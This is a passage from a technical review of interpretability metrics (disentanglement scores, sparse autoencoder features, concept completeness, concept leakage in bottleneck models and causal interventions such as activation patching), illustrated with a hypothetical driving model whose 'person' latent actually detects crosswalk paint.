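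So the score depends on which factors someone thought to annotate, and labelling more of them doesn't help unless they include the one the latent actually detects. If the encoder also had a latent for rain, and someone labelled people and rain, each factor would have exactly one latent. DCI disentanglement and compactness would then both be 1, with no problem about the logarithm, even though the latent named after people would still detect paint.

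Carbonneau and colleagues think it is good for a score to be insensitive to missing labels, since nobody can label everything in real data. They built eight factors and eight latents that matched them perfectly, then computed the scores with fewer and fewer of the factors. Most scores stayed at their maximum. Favouring such scores makes sense for their factors, which were independent of each other. With correlated factors, the same stability means that it may be impossible to tell from the score that a label is missing.

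### How far the scores agree

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) compared disentanglement scores on models trained on several image collections. On simple pictures of flat shapes and variants of them, all the scores but one ranked the models in a similar order. On the other collections, the scores agreed mildly. MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed most, although MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest this is because the number of latents links the two properties. If there are as many latents as factors and at least one latent must encode each factor, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness.

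In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained over 14,000 models with six methods. Most of the variation in scores came from the random seed and the training settings rather than the method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. They also proved that unsupervised training can't guarantee disentangled latents without further assumptions about the models and the data, because an entangled set of latents can always explain the same observations equally well.

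To see how the disagreement between scores affects model choice, Carbonneau and colleagues trained one kind of model with 36 different settings on each of two image collections, then ranked the trained models by each score. The rankings were often only weakly related, and some pairs of scores were inversely related. Two engineers looking for the most disentangled model could easily have picked different ones by using different scores.

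### Flaws in the scores

Some of the disagreement comes from defects in the metrics. Carbonneau and colleagues looked for these by defining the latents by hand as functions of the factors, so that they knew what each score should be. One test copied each factor into two latents, and another into four. DCI compactness computed with a random forest correctly fell to 0.7 with two copies and 0.4 with four. With a lasso it stayed at 1, because the lasso gives weight to one copy and none to the rest. MIG and SAP were 0 in both tests, because the two best latents for each factor were equally good.

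This last result makes a low MIG hard to interpret. An encoder with two perfect latents for people gets a MIG of 0 for that factor, while the paint detector z1 gets 0.71. Even random latents scored over 0.3 for both disentanglement and compactness on the lasso version of DCI, because a useless regression still has some weights larger than others. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice, with a separate result for each factor, though it is slow and needs careful tuning.

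Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, describe a case where MIG falls although the model has improved. The data contain equal numbers of blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles. One latent, a, is 0 for blue squares and 1 for yellow circles, and a coin flip decides its value for the other two kinds. Someone who sees only a can guess the colour correctly 75% of the time, and the shape equally often. A second latent, b, is noise. The information in a about either factor is

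1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

so MIG is 0.19 for both colour and shape.

Suppose that after more training b predicts shape with 70% accuracy, which is about 0.12 bits. The model is now closer to the ideal, in which a carries only colour and b only shape, because b now carries some information about shape, although a still does too. But the gap for shape shrinks from 0.19 to 0.07, and the average MIG falls from 0.19 to 0.13.

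Mahon and colleagues blame the way MIG picks latents. It picks the best latent for each factor without regard to the other factors, so a represents both factors. They prefer to assign a different latent to each factor, as MCC does, and then measure how accurately each factor can be predicted from its latent alone. This score, adjusted for guessing, rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

This is a fair complaint about MIG as an overall score, but it is less convincing as a complaint about MIG as a measure of compactness, because shape has spread from one latent to two. Mahon and colleagues report that DCI falls too, but they average its disentanglement and compactness scores. When the two are scored separately, with mutual information as the importance, disentanglement rises from 0 to 0.24 and compactness falls from 1 to 0.52, which describes the change quite well.

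Their other objection is that most scores evaluate each latent separately, so they miss a concept that only two latents together encode. For example, two latents might differ exactly when a person is in the path. If an encoder contained this pair as well as a latent equal to c, MIG for c would be 1, as if that latent alone encoded c. Somebody who monitored or edited that latent would miss the copy in the pair, which the model might be using.

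To find such copies, Mahon and colleagues remove the latent assigned to a factor and train a small neural network to predict the factor from the rest. They tested variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a few latents and then reconstruct it. For one common type of VAE, trained on rendered 3D shapes, a network that used all the latents predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy. Removing the assigned latent lowered accuracy by only 8 points on average. The assigned latent alone scored about 20% after adjusting for guessing.

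They also tested combinations that were missing from training, a simple analogue of a person on a road with no crosswalk. They left out every image with a particular combination of shape and size, trained both the VAE and a classifier on the remaining images, and tested them on the missing ones. The same type of VAE got both properties right in about 15% of cases, compared with almost 100% when the test images were a random sample. The classifier wasn't trained on the missing combinations either, so it may account for some of the errors, although a simpler linear classifier did even worse.

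Across six methods and three datasets, accuracy on this test had a correlation of 0.85 with Mahon and colleagues' own single-latent score, 0.57 with MIG and 0.46 with DCI disentanglement. Much of this may reflect differences between the datasets, because almost every method did little better than guessing on two of them. On the 3D shapes alone, MIG's correlation was 0.80, close to the single-latent score's 0.85, and six methods are too few to show which score predicts accuracy better.

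### When factors are correlated in the data

Most disentanglement benchmarks contain every combination of factors equally often, unlike real footage. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models to study what happens when two factors are correlated. Their example is height and foot length. The latents are normally independent under a VAE's prior, so if height and foot length each had a latent, the model would generate many tall people with tiny feet. A model that mixes the two factors can fit the data better, and Träuble and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, only an entangled model can reach the best fit.

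The experiments support this. In one set of 3D scenes, the size of an object was made to depend strongly on the viewing angle. The trained models typically used two latents for this pair, one that followed the correlation (larger size together with larger angle) and one for departures from it. On a score for how hard it is to separate two factors, this pair averaged 0.38, while the median for the other pairs was 0.09. Without the correlation, the pair's average was 0.08. In the two other image collections with a reported score, the effect was in the same direction but much smaller.

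Standard scores did not reveal the problem because they are averaged over all factors. If eight out of ten factors score 1 and the two correlated ones score 0, the average is still 0.8.

A driving model trained in this way might produce a more confusing latent than z1, such as the average of c and n, which is 1 when both people and markings are present, ½ when only one is, and 0 when neither is. Its correlation with people on the training roads would be about 0.97, higher than the 0.9 of z1. On a road with no markings, a person would raise the latent to only ½, and whether the car brakes would depend on where someone had set the threshold.

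The entanglement isn't hard to reduce once the factors involved are known. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a small correction to the two latents, and the score for the pair fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Another method, which needs no labels, trains on pairs of images that differ in only one factor, and it often achieved perfect DCI disentanglement despite the correlation. Video could supply such pairs, for example two frames of the same crosswalk just before and after somebody steps onto it.

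Correlated factors can also distort the scores themselves. Take two factors with equal variance and a fixed encoder that mixes them:

z₁ = v₁ + 0.9 v₂ and z₂ = 0.9 v₁ + v₂

If the factors are independent, MCC is 0.74. If their correlation is 0.9, as it is for people and markings, MCC is 0.98, because a mixture of two nearly identical factors closely resembles each of them. Joshi and colleagues prove that for similar mixtures MCC approaches 1 as the correlation does. In their tests, DCI disentanglement has the opposite problem and drops almost to 0 for encoders that mix the factors but lose no information. Joshi and colleagues recommend the R² of a linear probe when factors are correlated. However, R² measures only informativeness, so it can't show whether the factors are in separate latents.

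They also tested latents that were pure noise. MCC reached 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples, and they consider MCC unreliable when there is more than one latent for every ten samples. The 0.83 probably comes from very small samples. According to their formula, chance correlations grow roughly as √(2 ln m / n) for m latents and n samples. For 544 latents, this is about 0.11 with 1,000 frames and 0.35 with 100. Either way, their advice to report a random encoder's score next to the real one is sensible.

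### Probes and sparse autoencoders under correlated concepts

Much of this evidence comes from small image models. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scores to language models and tested whether a good score means that one can change a concept without changing the others.

The training set contained about 382,000 sentences generated from a grammar, so the correct labels were known for four concepts in each sentence: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). A typical sentence is about a brilliant scientist celebrating remarkable findings. Repeating some kinds of sentence controlled how often two concepts occurred together, such as positive sentiment and science. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlations. This setup suits a safety question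 because it shows what a latent learned from correlated data does once the correlation is gone.

Mueller and colleagues ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. On the models' activations, they trained linear probes with the labels and several types of sparse autoencoder without them. One type, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the differences between pairs of sentences. They then computed MCC using the best-matching feature for each concept.

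Probes scored well above the autoencoders at most levels of correlation, so Mueller and colleagues advise using probes if one knows in advance which concepts to look for. But the probes' scores held steady only up to a training correlation of about 0.5 and fell sharply from 0.9, which is the correlation between people and markings in the crosswalk example. The sparse shift autoencoder was generally among the best of the unsupervised methods, and its score stayed about the same even at the highest correlation. The method's theory predicts this, although nobody should expect the method to work for concepts that always occur together.

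An extended version of DCI helped explain why the autoencoders' MCC was far from perfect. Disentanglement was high, as most features responded to one concept. Informativeness was also high, and so was explicitness, which here means how simple a probe can be and still read the concept. But compactness was low because each concept was spread over many features. Adding features to a probe generally stopped helping much after about ten.

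The sparse autoencoders' high disentanglement scores may be inflated. Joshi and colleagues raised this score from about 0.42 to 0.80 for an encoder that mixed all its factors, just by giving it more latents per factor, and sparse autoencoders have far more features than there are concepts here. Inflation is unlikely to fully explain the high scores, though, because the language models' original activations also far outnumber the concepts and scored lower.

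On these results, Mueller and colleagues expected that changing a concept's top feature would affect mainly that concept. To test this, they set the feature to five times its highest value in training, let the model continue its computation and used probes on the final layer to see how much each concept had changed. They define

selectivity = change in the target concept / sum of changes in the other concepts

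Each value, such as "science" or "past tense", counts as a concept in this ratio, and other values of the target's own category don't count. The average selectivity over features was:

| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia, training correlation 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

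The target concept changed as intended, but many other concepts changed too. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. That sum covers seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect is a bit less than half the size of the intended one, which is still large for features with nearly perfect disentanglement scores. Some features did much better than the average. A stronger correlation in training made no consistent difference.

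Mueller and colleagues tested whether the features interfere with each other inside the model by changing two at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, so the features act independently of each other. But each feature still affects several concepts. Showing that two features don't interact therefore isn't enough to show that either affects only its own concept.

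The study has limits. Sentences from a grammar with four concepts are much simpler than ordinary text, and setting a feature to five times its maximum takes the model well outside its normal range, which may account for some of the side effects. The side effects may also have occurred because Mueller and colleagues changed the wrong features. They chose the features that best matched the concept in the input, but earlier research they cite found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept and those that control it in the output. When they instead chose features by their influence on the final probes, the effects were larger but selectivity was slightly lower.

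## Concept completeness and concept leakage

Disentanglement scores compare latents with labels but do not measure how the model uses the latents. Concept completeness measures how much of the model's task performance one can recover from a given set of concept scores. If ten named latents were enough to reproduce nearly all of a driving model's decisions, their completeness score would be high even if the names were wrong, because the names are not used to calculate it.

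### The completeness score

*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim et al., 2019) splits a trained model at one of its layers. The lower part turns an input x into latents, and the upper part, h, turns the latents into a prediction. A concept is a direction in the space of latents, and its score is the inner product of the latents with that direction, set to 0 if the product is below a threshold. Long inputs have a separate set of scores for each image patch or phrase.

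Let v(x) be the full list of concept scores. Yeh and colleagues train a map m that turns v(x) back into a complete set of latents. They feed these into the unchanged upper part h and count how often the prediction matches the correct label y:

A_concepts = max over m of P[h(m(v(x))) = y]

The completeness score compares this with the full model's accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of guessing from both:

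completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

In one experiment, the model classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts together had a completeness of 0.97, so classifying reviews from their scores alone was about 89% accurate. The phrases closest to two of the concepts were mostly negative, and those closest to the other two were mostly positive.

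The choice of chance level, A_chance, strongly affects completeness when the event is rare. Suppose a car should brake in 2% of frames and its model predicts this perfectly. A predictor given only a concept score that never changes can still reach 98% accuracy by never braking. The score's completeness is 0.96 if A_chance is set to 50%, but 0 if A_chance is set to 98%, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

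Some studies leave out the correction. In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) studied graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules and discussion threads. They grouped the latents into clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and reported how accurately a simple classifier could predict the label from the clusters. This accuracy ranged from 0.678 to 1.000 across seven datasets. For molecules that might cause mutations, it was 0.713, compared with 0.869 for the network itself, and they concluded that they needed more clusters. If half of the molecules were mutagenic, the formula of Yeh and colleagues would give a completeness of 0.58.

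On the dataset where the clusters scored 1.000, the network's accuracy was 0.952. If the classifier was predicting the true labels, it did better than the network, and the formula would give a completeness above 1. A new classifier can use information that is present in the network but not used in the network's predictions. This is one reason Yeh and colleagues keep h fixed.

### What the learned map can recover

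The definition uses the best possible map m, but in practice researchers have to choose a family of maps and train one. Yeh and colleagues use a small neural network with 500 hidden units. As with probes, a map that is too weak makes the score too low, and a powerful one makes a high score harder to interpret.

With enough concepts, completeness is guaranteed. In a layer with 544 latents, the inner products with 544 linearly independent directions determine every latent. Without the threshold, a map can recover them exactly, so completeness is 1 even if somebody picked the directions at random. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) proves a more general result for concept scores C(x) and any function η that tries to reproduce the model's output f(x) from them:

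min over η of error(f, η ∘ C) ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error measures how well the latents can be rebuilt from the concept scores, and the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the model's output can change with the latents. A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs a layer almost perfectly therefore has almost complete features, even if no one has named any of them. Completeness is informative only when there are far fewer concepts than latents.

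A low score can also mislead readers about individual concepts. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs whether an odd number of coins show heads. All the coins together have a completeness of 1, but leaving out any one coin reduces it to 0, although each remaining coin is as important as before.

### Sufficient under any name

In the crosswalk example, the paint detector z1 determines every braking decision. As the only concept on the list, under the name "person in the path", it therefore recovers all of the model's 95% accuracy:

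completeness = (0.95 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) = 1

The name is wrong and the score is perfect. Renaming z1 "crosswalk marking" would also give 1, because the calculation doesn't involve the name.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, work out what the score reduces to when the concept and the prediction each have two values, +1 and −1. They replace the true label with the model's own prediction h(x), since they want to explain the model and not the world. The recovered accuracy is then

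A_concepts = ½ + ½ Σ |E[h(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ)

where the sum runs over ℓ = +1 and ℓ = −1. To see why, take all the inputs with the same concept value. The best guess for them is the model's more common prediction, and it is right with probability (1 + |E[h]|)/2. Averaging over the two concept values gives the formula. The absolute value means that a concept and its opposite get the same score. Everything else in the formula is a frequency with which the concept and the prediction occur together.

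The formula can also be applied to concept scores that come from human labels instead of a latent. When a person is in the path, the model brakes 95% of the time, so the average of h is 0.9. Without a person, the average is −0.9. The recovered accuracy is 0.95, and since the model predicts its own output perfectly, the completeness of the human labels is (0.95 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.9, compared with 1 for the latent named "person in the path".

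The gap grows in a town where people and markings are unrelated. The completeness of z1 for the model's decisions stays at 1 because the car still brakes for markings, while the completeness of the person labels drops to 0.

Feng and colleagues describe completeness as a measure of sufficiency, meaning that the concept is enough to predict the output. They contrast it with necessity, which they connect to how sensitive the output is to a concept direction. A sufficient concept can easily be a nuisance feature. When Yeh and colleagues searched for complete concepts in a classifier of animal photographs, one they found was grass, which was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. They explain this by where these animals appear, so grass may describe the classifier accurately but is a poor way to recognise the animals themselves.

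### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A concept bottleneck model is a network designed to make its decisions from a list of concepts. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a concept encoder, which predicts a score for each concept, followed by a label predictor, which takes only those scores as input. A person can correct a wrong score while the model is in use. For example, changing a black bird's size from "medium" to "large" may change the prediction from crow to raven.

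The concept scores in this design are usually probabilities between 0 and 1, and a probability can carry more information than the yes-or-no label it is supposed to predict. Leakage is the presence of this extra information in a concept score. Because of leakage, the listed concepts may not fully explain every decision, even though the design seems to guarantee that they do.

For example, suppose a car should brake if there is a person in its path or a red light. A person is in the path in half of the frames, and the light is red in a fifth of them, independently of whether a person is there. The bottleneck has a single concept, "person in the path". With perfect labels for this concept, the best rule is to brake only when a person is in the path, which is right in 90% of frames. Always braking is right in 60%. Compared with a perfect model, the labels therefore have a completeness of (0.9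 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

Now train both parts together, with a penalty for wrong concepts and another for wrong decisions. The encoder might learn to output these scores:

| Situation | Score for "person in the path" | Car brakes if the score is above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.9 | yes |
| No person, red light | 0.2 | yes |
| No person, no red light | 0.02 | no |

If a score above 0.5 counts as a person, the concept is right in every frame. The braking decision is also right in every frame, so completeness rises from 0.75 to 1. But the score for people now also encodes red lights. An engineer who sees 0.2, checks that the road is clear and corrects the score to 0 will send the car through the red light.

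Training on the task encourages leakage, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found it even when the encoder had not been trained on the task. They took handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an encoder for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to predict whether a digit was odd or even from these two probabilities. The correct concept labels were "no" for every image, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A predicted probability depends on how far the image is from the encoder's decision boundary, and this distance contains a good deal of information about which digit it is.

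An incomplete concept list makes leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the task was to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true yes-or-no labels for those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores predicted the sign of the missing number with an AUC of about 0.75.

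Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes most of this information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding lowered accuracy to about 50% on datasets designed to have uninformative concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding may not be enough when there are many concepts, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about the input.

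*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes sufficient representations, which retain all the information about a concept, from minimal ones, which contain no other information. Training a score to predict its concept encourages only sufficiency.

### Impurity and alignment scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, compare what a learned score reveals about other concepts with what the true label would reveal. For k concepts, they train a small network to predict each concept j from each learned score ĉᵢ and record the AUC in a matrix π(ĉ, c). They do the same with the true labels to get π(c, c). The oracle impurity score is

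OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1, and 0 means that the learned scores predict the concepts exactly as well as the true labels do. Using the true labels as a baseline avoids penalising a score for correlations that exist in the data.

The niche impurity score measures whether information about a concept is spread over several learned scores. For each concept, it removes the learned scores whose correlation with the concept is above a threshold, predicts the concept from the rest, and averages the AUC over concepts and thresholds. A value of 0.5 means the remaining scores predict the concepts no better than chance on average.

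They tested both measures on artificial scores for five concepts. In the pure version, each score was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each of these ranges into 16 slots and used the choice of slot to encode the other four concepts, so any one score revealed all five. Between the pure and impure versions, OIS rose from 0.05 to 0.23 and the niche score from 0.66 to 0.72. The mutual information gap was 0.999 for both versions, and DCI disentanglement fell only from 1.00 to 0.995.

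In a more realistic test, they trained a bottleneck model on pictures of simple shapes, where 75% of the backgrounds had a colour that indicated the class. On pictures without these colours, the model still predicted the concepts accurately but predicted the class poorly. Its impurity scores were higher than those of a model trained on the original pictures, which suggests that its concept scores also encoded the background colour.

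OIS is much less useful for detecting a score that tracks the wrong concept from the start. Suppose a driving model has two concept scores, "person in the path" and "crosswalk marking", and both equal z1. On the training roads, OIS is about 0.07, close to the 0.05 of the pure artificial scores, because true person labels would also predict markings well. In a town where people and markings are unrelated, OIS is 0.71. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes a similar gap, in which both impurity scores failed to distinguish concept predictors that used the right part of the input from ones that relied on other parts.

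The concept alignment score from *Concept Embedding Models* asks whether inputs with similar representations have the same label. For each concept, one groups the inputs into clusters according to their representation of that concept and computes

homogeneity = 1 − H(c | cluster) / H(c)

The alignment score averages this over concepts and numbers of clusters. It is 0.71 for z1, the same as the mutual information. It is 1 for the leaky score that encodes red lights, because people and non-people always end up in different clusters. So the alignment score detects some wrong concepts but can miss leakage completely.

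This matters for judging concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a number. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that these models' alignment scores matched or exceeded those of ordinary bottleneck models, and that their task accuracy was up to 45 percentage points higher. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) attributes that accuracy mainly to leaked task information.

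### Measuring leaked task information

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information. For the task label y, their concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

averaged over concepts. In the red-light example, the learned score determines the right decision completely, while the true person label provides only 63% of the information, so CTL is 0.37. Their interconcept leakage score, ICL, makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts, asking whether two learned scores reveal more about each other than the true labels do.

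Ordinary accuracy could not distinguish some pairs of models. On one set of rendered 3D shapes, two models predicted every concept and class correctly. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones did not change one model's accuracy but lowered the other's by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL were both higher for the model whose accuracy fell.

Across eight datasets and settings, the correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from −0.06 to 0.82 for OIS. OIS was also well above 0 for models that pass on only yes-or-no concepts and were trained without an incentive to leak, and it varied widely across repeated measurements of the same model. CTL therefore seems the better choice for measuring leaked task information, although *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both impurity scores.

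CTL doesn't detect the crosswalk error either. If the right decision is to brake for people, z1 contains 0.71 bits about that decision and the true label contains 1 bit. The difference is negative, so CTL is 0. Parisini and colleagues reasonably interpret a negative difference as poor concept learning, but a report that lists only CTL would show a perfect result.

Other measures compare accuracies instead of mutual information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the concepts from least to most relevant to the task and measures how much better the learned concepts predict the label than the true ones do. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated the extra information by training classifiers and found that the choice of classifier affected how stable the estimate was.

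The newer benchmarks have mostly adopted these ideas. *CBM-Bench* (2026) reports CTL. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept information and checks whether a model still beats chance. One popular design leaked strongly because its label predictor could predict the class from the exact values of the concept scores.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) shows that a model can get a very low leakage score because it does not need its concepts to predict the label. In a single training run of each of four designs, CTL was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicted the label directly from the image.

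### Whether leakage is always harmful

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to try to eliminate leakage. A list of concepts is complete if nothing else in the input helps to predict the label, and real lists are rarely complete. A model that uses only an incomplete list has to be inaccurate. The paper proposes "benign leakage", where the model keeps the missing information but stores it apart from the component that changes when somebody corrects a concept.

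He tested this on a bird classifier with 22 labelled concepts and 500 additional unlabelled latents. During training, he penalised mistakes the classifier made when given the true concepts. The classifier identified 73% of birds correctly, compared with 48% for a model that used only the 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. For a typical species, they shared more than four of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about the same overlap as between two non-leaky models trained from different random seeds.

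This argument is good for a classifier that must be accurate and accept corrections, but for a safety specification its strength depends on what the proof assumes. A filter that reads only the component for "person in the path" isn't harmed by extra information in other components. But a proof that braking depends only on the listed concepts fails if 500 unnamed latents also affect the brakes. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts and distribution shift are legitimate safety concerns, but regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to solve it.

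### Completeness in an audit

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, suggest labelling a set of concepts, computing their completeness score and looking for more concepts if it is too low. This is probably the best use of the score, because if the listed concepts can't reproduce the model's decisions, the model must be using something that isn't on the list.

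For the crosswalk model, an auditor should use human labels as the concept scores and the car's own braking as the target. "Person in the path" then has a completeness of 0.9. The missing 0.1 comes from the 5% of frames in which the car brakes when nobody is in the path or fails to brake when somebody is. In these frames, the auditor would find empty crosswalks and people crossing away from the markings. Adding "crosswalk marking" to the list of concepts raises completeness to 1. If the auditor had used z1 as the score for people, completeness would already have been 1, and the auditor would have had no reason to look at these frames.

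A shortfall can also come from a map that is too weak or from errors in the labels. A perfect detector of people would also score 0.9 if the human labels were wrong in a random 5% of frames. The auditor can tell these cases apart by checking whether the disagreements have something in common, such as paint. As with probes, this works only if the footage contains people without markings or markings without people.

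## Interventions on the latent and on the world

An auditor working from footage has only the combinations of people and markings that the camera happened to record. In an experiment, researchers can instead change the latent and observe the output, which tests whether the model uses the latent. They can also change the world and observe the latent, which tests whether the latent follows the concept. Reports often don't distinguish these tests, although they can give opposite results.

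In the crosswalk example, setting z1 to 1 always makes the car brake, and setting it to 0 always makes it drive on. But adding a person to the scene while leaving the markings alone never changes z1. Someone who only sets z1 would find a perfect causal effect on braking and might think this confirms the name "person in the path". If a latent equals c but the braking rule ignores it, adding a person would change the latent, but setting the latent would not affect braking.

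Both experiments are interventions in the sense used in causal modelling. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, define a hard intervention as one that replaces whatever normally determines a variable with a constant. The notation is do(c = 1). On the training roads, z1 is on in 95% of the frames that contain a person:

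P(z1 = 1 | c = 1) = 0.95

If somebody edited a person into every frame without touching the paint, z1 would be on only in the half of frames with markings:

P(z1 = 1 | do(c = 1)) = 0.5

Removing all the people would also give 0.5, so people have no effect on z1.

### Removing a concept

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a concept is to delete it from the latents and see what happens to the output. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this to a model whose training has finished. Researchers train a linear probe with weights w and remove its direction from every latent vector:

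z′ = z − (w · z / ‖w‖²) w

Researchers train a linear probe to predict the concept from the latents, remove the probe's direction, and repeat with a new probe until no linear probe does better than guessing. They then feed the altered latents into the rest of the model. The score is the drop in task accuracy, compared with the drop after removing the same number of random directions, since removing enough directions would damage any model.

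For the crosswalk model, the probe puts all its weight on z1, so removal fixes z1 at 0. The car then never brakes, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. Removing the noise latent z2 changes nothing. This shows that braking depends on what the researchers deleted, but it doesn't show whether they deleted people or markings. Kumar and colleagues found that probes can rely partly on other features, so removal can delete some of those features too, even when the latents do contain the concept.

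Removal can also miss a concept that linear probes can't detect, such as one encoded in whether two latents differ, because the procedure would stop before deleting anything.

### Swapping latents between inputs

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests a more specific claim about how a model uses a concept. Researchers write an algorithm they think the model follows, for example "set v to 1 if there is a person in the path, and brake if v is 1". They run the model on a base frame x and a source frame x′, copy the latent from the source run into the base run, and run the rest of the model. They also run the algorithm on x, but with v set to its value for x′. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the model and the algorithm give the same output.

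After z1 is swapped, the car brakes if the source frame has markings, whereas the algorithm brakes if the source frame has a person. The car and the algorithm agree on 95% of pairs, so IIA is 0.95, the same as the probe's accuracy. If v stands for markings instead, IIA is 1. Researchers intervene on the model to measure IIA, but the labels for v still come from the same footage.

Individual swaps are more informative than their average. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes running the swaps for all pairs in a sample and grouping inputs that can replace one another, requiring each group to be at least 98% consistent. In the crosswalk example, the frames in which people and markings agree would form a consistent group. Swaps would fail whenever the source came from the other 5% of frames, which show that the name is wrong.

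A concept is often spread over many latents, so researchers have to find it before they can swap it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this with an invertible function φ, called the alignment map, which converts the latents to new coordinates. Researchers choose how many coordinates will represent v. For each pair of inputs, they compute φ(z) and φ(z′), copy the chosen coordinates from one to the other, convert back with φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the model. They then adjust φ by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed, so that the output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the training labels are what the algorithm would have done if one variable had been different and everything else the same. The final score is IIA on held-out pairs.

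In the original version, φ is a rotation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. An earlier study found no groups of neurons in the network that corresponded to these steps, but it found matches after a rotation.

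### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS trains φ on the desired answers, so it has the same weakness as a powerful probe. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how serious this is. If φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable
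- no layer loses information about the input
- some state of each layer produces each possible output
- the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers
- the network solves the task

Roughly, because every input produces different activations in each layer, φ can identify the input, compute v from it and store v in a separate coordinate. The inverse map can then send each swapped state to a latent that produces the required output. The theorem doesn't cover every world model, because an encoder that discards part of the image violates the condition that no information is lost.

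Their experiments show that this happens in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, flexible maps reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences that introduce two people, say Juana and Kristi, and end with Kristi giving something to someone, so the right continuation is "Juana". With a flexible map, IIA was 100% on models with random weights. One of the models began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had a nearly perfect IIA on it at every stage of training.

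The search failed for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object. The algorithm stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the language-model experiment, these approached a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly as the model improved. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction intuitively appealing but say they can't justify it formally. The IIA of linear maps also sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy, which suggests that even these maps learn part of the task.

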